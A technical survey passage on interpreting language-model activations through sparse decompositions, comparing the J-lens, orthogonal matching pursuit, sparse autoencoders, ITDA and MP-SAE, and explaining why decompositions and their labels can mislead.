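The J-lens dictionary is not a neutral sample of the model's directions. Ostrow and colleagues show that for any direction v of unit length, the length of Jv is the product of three factors:

- the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final layer
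- how well these effects agree across later token positions
- how well they agree across contexts

A direction can have large effects that cancel in the average, for example if it promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half. The topic of a document should survive averaging because it affects many later positions in a similar way, while grammatical information that changes with every word should largely cancel out. This may be one reason why J-lens words are mostly abstract concepts. Because effects can cancel, a missing word is weak evidence that the information is missing.

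Each token's J-lens vector is a mixture of the directions that survive. Writing J as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, as in the singular value decomposition of an attention head, gives

Jᵀu = σ₁(u₁·u)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·u)v₂ + …

where u is again the token's vocabulary vector. Two tokens therefore get similar atoms if their vocabulary vectors overlap similarly with the strongest output directions. Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on two-layer transformers trained to track hidden states in artificial sequences, where it predicted the order in which the lens ranked those states. They also propose lenses that emphasise rapidly changing information. They did not test the predictions about coherence in a large language model.

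Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate the lens to ordinary regression. Let y be the average of the final-layer vectors at the current and later positions. If the activations x followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would be

J = Cov(y, x) Cov(x)⁻¹,

which is the matrix of the best linear prediction of y from x. In reality the activations are not Gaussian and the network is not linear, and both facts introduce errors. In Qwen3-8B, these errors were largest in early layers, which offers an explanation for the noisy readouts there.

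Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are too far from Gaussian for this argument, since a few coordinates take extreme values. Gurnee and colleagues' results also count against it. They found that the tuned lens, a linear map trained to predict the model's output, tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate concepts that the J-lens reveals. If averaging Jacobians amounted to fitting a good predictor, the two lenses would probably behave more alike, although their targets differ somewhat.

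Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the influence between layers. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or a close neighbor, and others involve a few positions that affect or depend on many others. Building the lens from only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest influence made it better at finding correct intermediate concepts. The atoms depend on how the averaging is done, so a decomposition should be checked with more than one version of the lens.

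### Not a subspace, and not every concept

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, and together they typically span the whole stream, so any activation is some combination of them. The J-space is smaller than the full space only because it limits the number of vectors in a combination, k, and excludes negative coefficients. It is not a separate part of the stream reserved for words, although its name suggests one. Adding two vectors from the J-space, each a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, can give one that can only be written with 50.

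Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-space as a union of cones, one for each choice of k J-lens vectors. Each cone contains all non-negative combinations of its k vectors. To compare two such unions, they propose measuring how differently the unions approximate the activations that occur in practice, and they suggest OMP as an efficient way to estimate this difference.

The definition is sound, but it limits what the swap experiments can show. The remainder is only what one particular algorithm did not capture using k words. It can still overlap with many J-lens vectors, and a larger k would move some of its content into the J-space. The experiments therefore show that a few J-lens vectors have unusually strong effects, but not that the model keeps verbal and non-verbal information in separate channels.

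A more practical limitation is that each atom stands for a single token. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", "photosynthesis" as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that a reader has to connect. A concept with no short name may not appear at all. Because the lens can return only words, its results cannot establish that the model itself represents concepts as words.

This may explain some of the failed swaps. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in questions about different properties of the concept, such as a country's capital or language. For countries, 42 of 48 swaps produced the right new answer, but for number words none of 48 did. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for the number words. An inexact vector probably matters more for interventions than for reading,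 because removing it leaves part of the concept behind and adding it also adds the error.

To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes passages that end just before the word would appear. The researchers average the activations at the end of these passages, subtract the average over all words, and multiply the result by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. On questions whose intermediate concept has one to four tokens, the J-lens gets much worse as the concept gets longer, while the template lens works about equally well at all lengths. By using the template lens to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, they could change the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concept, and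 each word requires a few hundred runs of the model.

They also trained a model to propose whole phrases for an activation, then used the phrases' template vectors as atoms in a non-negative fit. At one point in a test scenario where the J-lens showed only "black", this "oracle lens" returned phrases such as "expose his affair and". On average, its phrases explained 31% of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5. This figure is not comparable with the 10% for single tokens, because it was measured after a rescaling that gives all directions equal variance. The method needs two additional trained models, and because it generates new atoms for each activation, decompositions of different inputs are harder to compare than with a fixed list of candidates.

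## How it relates to sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

OMP and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both describe an activation as a sum of a few atoms, each multiplied by a coefficient. OMP runs a new search for each vector, whereas an SAE computes all the coefficients in one pass through a trained encoder. The single pass takes little enough compute to run on billions of activations, but it is less exact, and its result can be meaningless for vectors unlike the encoder's training data.

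### Dictionary and solver

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f = σ(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + m.

The rows of E are the reading vectors of the SAE's features, the columns of D are the atoms, and b and m are constant vectors. σ is a ReLU or a similar function that sets most coefficients to zero. Training adjusts E, D, b and m together so that x̂ is close to x while f has few nonzero entries.

Classical sparse coding has a dictionary D but no encoder E. It alternates between finding the coefficients with an iterative algorithm and improving D, and it has to run that algorithm again for every new vector. An SAE instead computes the coefficients with a trained encoder. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the encoder is trained once and then reused for all later inputs.

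The dictionary and the solver can come from different methods. For example, one can train an SAE, keep its decoder D and offset m, discard its encoder E and encoder bias b, and run OMP on x − m. Researchers call this inference-time optimisation. ITDA and MP-SAE also use matching pursuit while building the dictionary.

| Method | Dictionary | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| OMP on labeled directions | Chosen beforehand | Search for each vector |
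| Classical sparse coding | Learned | Iterative optimisation for each vector |
| SAE | Learned | One encoder pass |
| Inference-time optimisation | From a trained SAE | Search for each vector |
| ITDA | Stored activations | Matching pursuit |
| MP-SAE | Learned | Matching pursuit, also during training |

Running a sparse autoencoder's encoder takes about as much computation as the first step of OMP, since both multiply x by one vector per atom. Selecting 20 atoms with OMP therefore takes roughly 20 times as much computation as an encoder pass. The extra computation is substantial when training on billions of activations but negligible for a few thousand reading vectors.

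### The amortisation gap

An encoder that computes each coefficient from a single reading vector can't be right for every sparse input. In the earlier example of three colours at 120 degrees, the encoder gives red and green coefficients of ½ each, instead of 1, when both are present. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this case, but red alone would then get a coefficient of 2. The reading vector for red has to give the same value whether or not green is present, so it must be perpendicular to green. For the same reason, it must be perpendicular to blue. In two dimensions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and it would give 0 even when red is present.

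Non-negative OMP gets this input right. Red and green tie in the first step, and whichever it selects gets a coefficient of ½. The remainder then has a product of ¾ with the other colour, and the refit gives both a strength of 1. (Ordinary OMP fails here. The three directions add up to zero, so red plus green equals minus blue, and the algorithm returns blue with a coefficient of −1.)

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove in general that an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU gets some inputs wrong when N features share M dimensions, with M smaller than N, and at least two features can be active at once. To get every input right, the encoder would need reading vectors that each have a dot product of 1 with their own atom and 0 with every other atom. These products would form the N × N identity matrix,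 which has rank N, but products between vectors in M dimensions form a matrix of rank at most M. The encoder fails even with a dictionary for which a better algorithm could recover every code. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones.

The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't establish how often the encoder errs or by how much. O'Neill and colleagues reconcile it with earlier results that a one-layer encoder close enough to the true dictionary finds the right support for most random codes. The proof also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers.

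To measure the gap, they generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between its coefficients and the true ones. When the methods were given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored almost 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and iterative optimisation that started from the SAE's coefficients scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, classical sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the rest. The gap between the two kinds of encoder was slightly wider in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, which compared only those two. None of these tests used matching pursuit, so they may understate what a good solver can do.

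The results on a real model were less favorable to iterative methods, which solve for each input separately. O'Neill and colleagues learned dictionaries of 16,896 atoms for the residual stream of GPT-2 small using an ordinary SAE, a hidden-layer encoder, and an iterative algorithm that ran 100 steps per batch. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each of 500 features per method, and a second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which passages activate the feature. The median F1 score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and the iterative algorithm, and 0.83 for the hidden-layer encoder. The researchers suspect that they trained the iterative version poorly, and they don't know why the hidden-layer encoder did so well.

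### Reading vectors and steering vectors

The encoder has a more basic problem with vectors that are not activations. Most of the evidence comes from steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behavior. Researchers often compute a steering vector by taking pairs of prompts that end in opposite answers, subtracting one activation from the other in each pair, and averaging the differences.

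Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, passed a Gemma 2 2B steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, through the encoder of a public SAE with 16,384 features. The most active feature had an activation of 95.0, and the same feature had an activation of 89.1 when the input was a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active features were the same for both vectors. Vectors for six other behaviors also produced the same top two features as the zero vector.

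The constant b causes this. Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, so b outweighs the product Ex. Making the vector longer doesn't help, because activations share a large common component that the subtraction removes. Typical activations are strongly negative along the reading vector of that top feature, and the SAE has learned a constant of 86.2 to offset this. A steering vector of any length lacks the common component, so the constant has nothing to offset.

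Reading vectors should have the same problem, since they aren't activations and contain no such component. Their length is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, but the encoder could return quite different features for the two versions. OMP returns the same atoms for both, with coefficients ten times as large for the scaled version, because it has no constants and every inner product grows by the same factor. The constant m should also be left out, since it describes the average activation.

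The other obstacle is that SAE coefficients can't be negative, but a difference between two activations needs negative coefficients for features that were more active on the subtracted prompt. Of the features that were active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. The encoder sets their coefficients to zero, and it can also activate unrelated features in their place. Mayne and colleagues describe a feature that fires strongly on the negative prompts and has a cosine of −0.82 with another feature that rarely fires on either kind. The steering vector points away from the first feature and therefore towards the second, so the encoder activates the second.

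A solver avoids the problem with the constant, but avoids this one only if it allows negative coefficients. Suppose a vector is exactly minus the first feature. Ordinary OMP compares the absolute values of the inner products, −1 and 0.82, so it selects the first feature and fits the vector exactly. Non-negative OMP can only select the second feature, with a coefficient of 0.82, which leaves about a third of the squared length unexplained. The gradient pursuit code that Google DeepMind published for SAE dictionaries also sets negative coefficients to zero, so anyone using it on reading vectors needs to change that step first.

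Even with signs allowed, the choice between two nearly opposite features can be close. Mayne and colleagues suggest that both readings may be valid, depending on which activation one adds the vector to. They also propose separately encoding the two activations whose difference is the vector, then subtracting the codes. This gives the encoder normal inputs and allows negative differences. Conmy and Nanda had already tried something similar with a steering vector about weddings in GPT-2 XL. The reconstructed vector steered noticeably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. When they built a vector from the ten most active features of the positive prompt, subtracting three to five features found only on the negative prompt improved it drastically. Subtracting codes isn't an option for a reading vector, because it isn't the difference of two known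 activations.

### Google DeepMind's replacement of the encoder

In the same 2024 notes, Lewis Smith used gradient pursuit in place of the encoder on ordinary activations, mainly to judge dictionaries separately from encoders. Smith took several SAEs trained with different sparsity penalties on the neurons of a one-layer language model, kept only their dictionaries, and ran gradient pursuit with different numbers of atoms. Smith then measured how well the model still predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

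At a given number of active atoms, gradient pursuit generally preserved the predictions much better than the original encoders did. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly, so the gain depended on the learned atoms. The best dictionary came from an SAE with an average of 99 active features, even when the pursuit could use far fewer atoms. With 20 atoms, it beat an SAE trained to use about 20. Keeping only the largest activations of the original encoder gave a similar result. A dictionary for short explanations may therefore be better if it comes from an SAE that was not very sparse. Smith found similar results in larger models and at other places in the network.

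Part of the improvement probably comes from better coefficients rather than better choices of atoms. SAEs trained with a penalty on coefficient size produce coefficients that are too small, as the lasso does, and gradient pursuit has no such penalty. One can separate the two effects by keeping the atoms the encoder selected and refitting their coefficients by least squares. Any improvement of OMP over this refit comes from selecting different atoms.

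The encoder and the pursuit did make different selections. For one interpretable feature, in an SAE with about 40 active features, the two agreed closely when the feature was strongly present, but their weak activations were barely correlated. Smith manually inspected a few features and found no obvious difference in interpretability. Smith didn't know whether the weak activations were mostly noise or whether the methods detect weak features differently.

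A reader of Conmy and Nanda's notes suspected that the solver mostly reproduces what the encoder found, and gets its lower error by adding weak atoms that happen to fit but are only noise. The reader proposed setting all activations below a small threshold to zero for both methods and checking whether the solver still has the lower error.

The suspicion is plausible, since even meaningless atoms lower the error. Gurnee and colleagues used a comparison with random directions to count the words in an activation. The same comparison would also help here, and it is easy to add to any OMP run.

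Smith advised against using gradient pursuit as a drop-in replacement for encoders without a more detailed study of interpretability. A powerful solver may also find features that the network doesn't use, because a network probably can't run an iterative algorithm to read its own activations. Smith considered this problem less serious when the dictionary comes from an SAE, since training with a simple encoder favors directions that a single linear map can read. However, the network might still not detect an atom on every input where the pursuit selects it.

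### What a better solver leaves unexplained

Replacing the encoder can reduce only the part of the error that the encoder causes. Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the whole error, x − x̂, in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from x to the error vector on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

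The linear part of the error suggests that the dictionary is incomplete. If an SAE has learned almost no atoms for some group of directions, whatever x contains along these directions ends up in the error, and a linear map can predict it. Larger SAEs had less linear error, as expected if they cover more of these directions. In the middle layers, however, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, when the number of active features was fixed.

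The nonlinear part also seems to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. When the researchers trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well, and its features were less interpretable. The nonlinear part still worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, the SAE dictionaries explained more of the variance in the activations, but most of the gain came from reducing the linear error. The nonlinear error fell only very slightly. It fell more when they used the outputs of SAEs from earlier parts of the network to predict the activation. So an imperfect encoder isn't the main source of the nonlinear error. Some of it may come from content that isn't a sparse sum of fixed directions, such as features that need several dimensions.

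### ITDA, a dictionary of stored activations

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* does without dictionary training. Its dictionary starts with some of the most common activations at one place in a language model. For each new activation, matching pursuit computes a reconstruction from the current dictionary. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, the method scales the activation to unit length and adds it as a new atom. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary. Finally, the method removes duplicates. (The pseudocode calls the coding step OMP, but the routine it specifies is plain matching pursuit.)

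Building a dictionary takes about 1% of the time and data that an SAE needs. For GPT-2 small, it took about 8 minutes, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. The researchers built dictionaries for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters from a million activations, on a consumer graphics card. At the time, the largest model with openly available SAEs had 27 billion parameters.

On two small Pythia models, replacing activations with ITDA reconstructions generally harmed predictions less than using reconstructions from ReLU SAEs, but more than using those from newer top-k SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features. On Gemma 2 2B, ITDA did substantially worse than SAEs. More data would not have helped, because the dictionaries had stopped improving after 1.2 million tokens. The researchers don't recommend ITDA where good SAEs already exist.

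Each atom is labeled with the passage and token that produced it, but this label can be misleading. For example, one atom for the 70-billion-parameter model comes from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help. It responds most strongly to offers of help with studying, so it reflects the surrounding text rather than the word itself.

Whole decompositions are also hard to read. For a token in a patent about a camera system, the atom with the largest coefficient, 4.2, comes from a related patent on electronic imaging. But another atom, with a coefficient of 2.0, comes from a passage about gathering information on labor pain, probably because both texts contain the phrase "information on". For a medical abstract about robot-assisted surgery, the atoms include a question about Python and a sentence about a LEGO set. Every stored activation contains many features, so selecting an activation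 for one useful feature also adds unwanted ones.

For a unit, however, stored activations have a convenient property. If an atom dᵢ is a stored activation xᵢ divided by its length, then

w·dᵢ = (w·xᵢ)/‖xᵢ‖,

which is the unit's own response to the stored passage, apart from the bias and a scale factor. The decomposition therefore expresses the response to a new input as a weighted sum of responses to known passages, plus w·r. This can be useful for finding comparable examples, but it leaves open what the passages have in common that the unit responds to.

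### Feature absorption and MP-SAE

Unlike inference-time optimisation, MP-SAE uses matching pursuit as the encoder during training as well as at inference. Training adjusts the atoms to reduce the error left after the pursuit. Costa and colleagues' model of handwritten digits, described earlier, had the same design. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) presents the main argument for this design, which concerns features arranged in a hierarchy, and tests it on larger models.

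Ordinary SAEs handle hierarchies badly because of feature absorption. Suppose a network represents every animal with an "animal" direction (1, 0) and adds a perpendicular direction (0, 1) for dogs, so a dog's activation is (1, 1). If the dictionary's atoms are these two directions, reconstructing the activation takes both, each with a coefficient of 1. If the dog atom is (0.71, 0.71) instead, it reconstructs the activation alone, with a coefficient of 1.41. Training for sparsity favors the second dictionary because it has fewer active atoms and a smaller sum of coefficients. The dog atom has then absorbed part of "animal", and the "animal" feature no longer fires on dogs.

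This can distort the explanation of a unit even when the decomposition has no error. A neuron with the reading vector (1, 0) responds to animals in general. On a dog, the decomposition gives "dog" a contribution of 1.41 · 0.71 = 1 and "animal" a contribution of 0. The contributions add up exactly to the neuron's input, but the neuron looks like a dog detector. Only a comparison with cats, horses and other animals would show that it detects animals in general.

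*From Flat to Hierarchical* argues that a sequential encoder suits hierarchies better. Parent and child directions tend to be perpendicular, while siblings such as "dog" and "cat" overlap. Once the encoder has subtracted the parent, the remainder contains mostly what distinguishes the child. Each selection is linear in the remainder, but the remainder depends on earlier selections, so the whole encoder is a nonlinear function of x and can detect features that no single reading vector could detect reliably.

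The first test used synthetic data with a known tree of 20 features, in which 3 of 11 parents had three children each. Ordinary SAEs merged children with their parents. A Matryoshka SAE, which must also reconstruct each activation from only its first few features, sometimes kept them separate, but it introduced spurious negative correlations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered the whole dictionary when siblings had a correlation of 0 or 0.3, and part of it at 0.6. At 0.9, it kept the hierarchy but represented several siblings with a single child feature.

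This test was probably too easy for MP-SAE. The 20 features were in a space of 20 dimensions, so there was no superposition. The other SAEs also had to reach a target number of active features, while MP-SAE could keep adding atoms until the remainder was almost zero. Absorption happens because representing a dog with one atom instead of two reduces the number of active features, and MP-SAE gained little from that reduction.

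On four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that MP-SAE explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active features. On combined image and caption data, ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate features for each kind of input, whereas many MP-SAE features responded to both. MP-SAE's error also kept falling when the researchers allowed more atoms than in training, while top-k SAEs often got worse. The same happened in a small language model trained on children's stories, though only after enough training. The researchers present MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchies, not as a better general-purpose SAE, and note that it may work poorly for features without a hierarchy.

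They also suggest that MP-SAE may capture some of the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues described. Gradient pursuit had only a small effect on that error, which is evidence against this, but not strong evidence, because the dictionaries it used came from SAEs with ordinary encoders. A dictionary trained together with matching pursuit could contain different features.

### The language-model replication

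A later, informal replication trained MP-SAEs with 32,000 atoms on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. It compared them with Matryoshka SAEs and with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of inputs, at averages of about 85 and 265 active features. All the SAEs were trained on the same 300 million tokens. MP-SAEs took up to about a day to train, compared with roughly two hours for the others, because each selection takes as much computation as a full encoder pass.

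MP-SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error at both levels of sparsity but did worse on the tests of feature quality. One test trains a classifier for a labeled concept on only 1 or 16 of an SAE's features, across more than 140 datasets. MP-SAEs scored clearly below the other types with both 1 and 16 features. They also had much more feature absorption, which their design was supposed to reduce. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest reconstruction error and the least absorption.

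The replication covers one layer of one model and a handful of training runs, and the absorption measure may not suit a sequential encoder. But the result makes sense. When the number of steps is fixed, an atom that combines "dog" and "animal" frees a step that the pursuit can use to reduce the error elsewhere. If the dictionary contains both the combined atom and the two separate ones, the combined atom has the largest product with (1, 1), so the pursuit selects it first. A sequential encoder therefore separates parent from child only if the dictionary already does.

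### Why lower error does not mean better features

Absorption is one case of a more general conflict between reconstructing inputs accurately from few features and having each feature represent a single concept. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats an SAE as a compression scheme, measuring the size of the compressed description by the number of active features and the loss of quality by the squared error. It argues that these two quantities are not enough to judge an SAE and adds a measure of how polysemantic the features are. At a fixed number of active features, the dictionary with the lowest error can be one whose atoms mix several concepts. For example, if two concepts often occur together, one atom that blends them equally can represent both, whereas an atom for only one of them leaves half of the squared length unexplained.

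The conflict also appears when researchers deliberately accept worse reconstruction. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) points out that ordinary SAEs encode each image patch separately. Rearranging the patches would not change the training objective, so the objective does not favor features that cover whole objects over features that cover scattered pieces. The paper's version encourages neighboring patches to share features and uses a second set of coefficients for local detail. On synthetic data with known concepts, it recovered the concepts better than ordinary SAEs did in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2 activations, its features matched labeled concepts better, but its reconstruction was worse, mainly in fine spatial detail.

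OMP also decomposes each vector separately, so it has the same weakness when applied to the patches of an image or the tokens of a sentence. The closest equivalent of the remedy is simultaneous OMP, but it forces all the vectors to use the same set of features, whereas the remedy only encourages this.

With a fixed dictionary of labeled directions, training cannot blend "animal" and "dog" to use one fewer atom. This is an advantage over MP-SAE, where the solver influences which atoms are learned. If the dictionary comes from an SAE, however, any absorption that happened during training still affects OMP's results. In that case, it is reasonable to choose the SAE by its results on absorption and probing, even if another SAE has a lower error, and to use OMP only to compute the coefficients.

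## From a decomposition to a claim about the unit

OMP returns a list of atoms with coefficients. A statement such as "this neuron detects red, round things" goes further, and it usually rests on an argument of this form:

1. The vector is a sum of a few atoms from the dictionary.
2. The algorithm found those atoms.
3. The label of each atom describes what the atom represents.
4. The unit responds to those atoms.
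5. So the unit detects the labeled concepts.

Step 1 is doubtful for language models because J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. Step 2 is hard to establish because the recovery guarantees for OMP rarely cover a dictionary of related words. Even if both hold, the labels can be wrong, the unit can respond in ways the list of contributions doesn't show, and the unit can respond to a concept without detecting it.

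### What a label covers

An atom's label records where it came from, such as the word whose embedding it is, but its direction can carry other content. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a list of animals and applied the J-lens after the first word, "shark". The top words included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". If a decomposition of this activation contained "submarine", it would probably reflect a connection with the sea rather than an actual submarine.

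*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* discusses a similar problem with experiments that swap one concept for another. In the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the vectors for "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for Frenchness. Replacing "France" would then change the answer even if the model never worked out the country as a separate step. The review considers this unlikely, because swapping the intermediate concept takes effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. But in a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so a label like "France" may be too narrow for those prompts.

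An accurate label may not explain why the concept is there. In tests with 40 concepts, Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about a given concept while it copied a sentence. The word "damn" reached the top five J-lens words on 82% of these trials, but never when the model was told to think about the concept. They tentatively interpret the word as a reaction to failing at the task, but acknowledge that the instruction alone might produce it.

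A missing label is also hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective. The model gave an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the top ten J-lens words at any position in the passage. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared in the top ten at three positions in the same passage.

A label can describe an atom well without describing the part of it that a decomposition uses. Suppose the atom "harbor" is 0.8 "ship" plus 0.6 "water", with the two directions perpendicular, and the dictionary has no atom for water alone. For an input that contains only water, (0, 1), OMP selects "harbor" with a coefficient of 0.6. A neuron that responds only to ships, with w = (1, 0), has a pre-activation of 0 on this input, but the decomposition includes a contribution of 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.48 from "harbor" and −0.48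 from the remainder. A neuron that responds only to water gets 0.36 from "harbor" and 0.64 from the remainder.

People usually check a label against the inputs on which the atom is strongest, and "harbor" would pass that check. A better check also includes inputs where OMP gives the atom a coefficient about as small as the one in this decomposition.

Strong examples also can't show where a feature fails to fire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) points out this limitation of activating texts and therefore measures sensitivity, the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to its activating examples. If a feature for harmful requests misses many of them, studying it shows how the model handles some harmful requests, but not harmful requests in general.

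*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) applies the same idea to paraphrases. It cautions that a low score doesn't always mean the feature is bad, because some rare features track a particular wording that the paraphrase removes. To apply the test to OMP, one paraphrases the input, decomposes it again, and counts how often each atom returns.

### When a decomposition is too long

In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) built an image classifier that computes its decisions from concepts. OMP decomposes CLIP's embedding of an image into text embeddings of descriptive phrases. The method discards the remainder, and a linear layer scores each class. The embedding describes a whole image, but each class score works like a single unit, with its own reading vector and constant. Because the remainder is discarded, the constant and the phrases' contributions add up exactly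 to the score.

The classifier's accuracy averaged 86.97% across 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier that used CLIP's features directly. The published explanations list three phrases per image. The list for a passion flower, for example, includes "purple-colored flowers" and "flower with a central stamen".

These explanations come from far longer decompositions. Gong and colleagues searched for the number of nonzero coefficients between 650 and the full number of candidate phrases. CLIP's shared space has only 768 dimensions, so 650 random directions would capture about 85% of a typical vector's squared length, and 768 independent ones would reproduce any vector exactly. This many phrases nearly form a new coordinate system. High accuracy then shows that little information was lost, but almost any phrases would give high accuracy.

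Three phrases out of 650 also give little information about the score. Suppose the 650 contributions are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about 2.5, while the three largest add up to only about 0.85. Those three would be almost the same whether the total was 2.5 or −2.5.

Gong and colleagues also asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations, and the volunteers mostly agreed that the phrases described visible features. But they saw only the top phrases, and only for images that the classifier got right, so we can't tell from their ratings how much the other phrases mattered.

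Shorter decompositions may be possible. In a separate test on three datasets, accuracy nearly levelled off once the classifier had 300 phrases to choose from, and was reasonable with 50. The method for choosing these phrases most clearly outperformed random sampling when the set was small, as expected if the meaning of the phrases matters less as their number grows.

One can measure how long an explanation of a single unit must be by sorting the contributions by absolute size, adding them to the bias one at a time, and counting how many it takes before the sum stays within, say, 10% of the full pre-activation. If five are enough, their labels are a candidate explanation, but if it takes 400, showing only the first three labels is misleading even if all three are correct.

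### Contributions and thresholds

Even when the list is short and the labels are correct, the contributions add up only to the pre-activation, and the unit's output also depends on the nonlinearity. Suppose "red" and "round" each contribute 0.6 to a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1, so that it fires only when the contributions total more than 1. Together they contribute 1.2 and the output is 0.2, but with either one alone the output is zero.

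The same two contributions produce different behavior at other thresholds:

| Threshold | Output for "red" alone | Output for "round" alone | Output for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The neuron adds up two independent pieces of evidence if its threshold is 0, but requires both at these strengths if its threshold is 1. The list "red 0.6, round 0.6" is correct in all three cases, so a reader can't use it to tell them apart.

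We also can't split the output by removing one concept at a time. At a threshold of 1, removing either "red" or "round" lowers the output from 0.2 to 0. The two effects add up to 0.4, twice the actual output.

Even the description "detects things that are both red and round" may be wrong. An input with more than 1.67 times as much red would make the neuron fire without any roundness. The decomposition of one input doesn't show whether such inputs occur in the data.

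### Gated neurons and attention

For a gated neuron with gate reading g and up reading u, a common formula is

output = g · σ(g) · u, where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ).

If g is 2 and u is 3, the output is about 5.3. If u changes to −3, the output becomes −5.3. If g is −1 and u is 3, the output is −0.8, because the gate function is slightly negative for negative inputs. A concept that raises u can therefore raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the value of g.

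Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, illustrate this with a neuron whose up vector reads the feature "*review* is the next word" and whose gate vector reads the feature "a verb comes next". If the gate reading is zero, the neuron's activation is zero, however strongly the input points to "review". Decomposing only the up vector would make the neuron look like a detector for "review".

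In 12 language models, they also found many neurons whose gate and up vectors are roughly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept, which they call double checking. If a dictionary has only one atom for that concept, that atom can't explain both vectors well. Its squared cosines with two perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so it leaves at least half of the squared length of one of them unexplained. OMP then has to use other labels to explain the rest, even though the neuron has a single theme.

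Attention heads multiply readings of two different tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) writes the score that determines how much token t attends to token s as

score = xₜᵀBxₛ,

where B combines the head's query and key weights. Decomposing both activations turns this into a sum over pairs, with one term for every atom in xₜ combined with every atom in xₛ. With 20 atoms on each side there are 400 terms, plus 41 that involve a remainder. A claim about a head therefore has to name pairs of concepts, such as a pronoun that looks for a name.

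The head then converts its scores into weights that add up to 1 over all the tokens it can attend to. If an atom in xₜ raises every score by the same amount, it changes none of the weights, however large its terms are. So the terms for one pair of tokens are meaningful only in comparison with those for other tokens.

Liu and Deng point out that a feature can also affect what a token attends to, or how much attention the token attracts, without resembling any recognisable word. A dictionary of words could miss such a feature.

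### Tracing a feature back through an MLP

Some units read from a place where the original concepts are no longer simple directions. An SAE trained on the output of an MLP layer is an example. Its features have reading vectors, but these apply to the MLP's output, and the MLP is a nonlinear function of the residual stream. To find out what in the stream activates a feature, one can approximate the MLP by a linear function around one input x₀. If e is the feature's reading vector and n is the gradient of e·MLP(x) at x₀, then near x₀

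e·MLP(x) ≈ e·MLP(x₀) + n·(x − x₀).

The vector n acts as a reading vector in the residual stream, so one can run OMP on it or take its product with every token embedding.

But n depends on x₀. For a ReLU MLP, n is a weighted sum of the reading vectors of the neurons active at x₀, so it changes when a neuron switches on or off. For the neuron above with a threshold of 1, the gradient equals the neuron's reading vector at an input with both concepts, but is zero at an input with only one, as if neither concept mattered.

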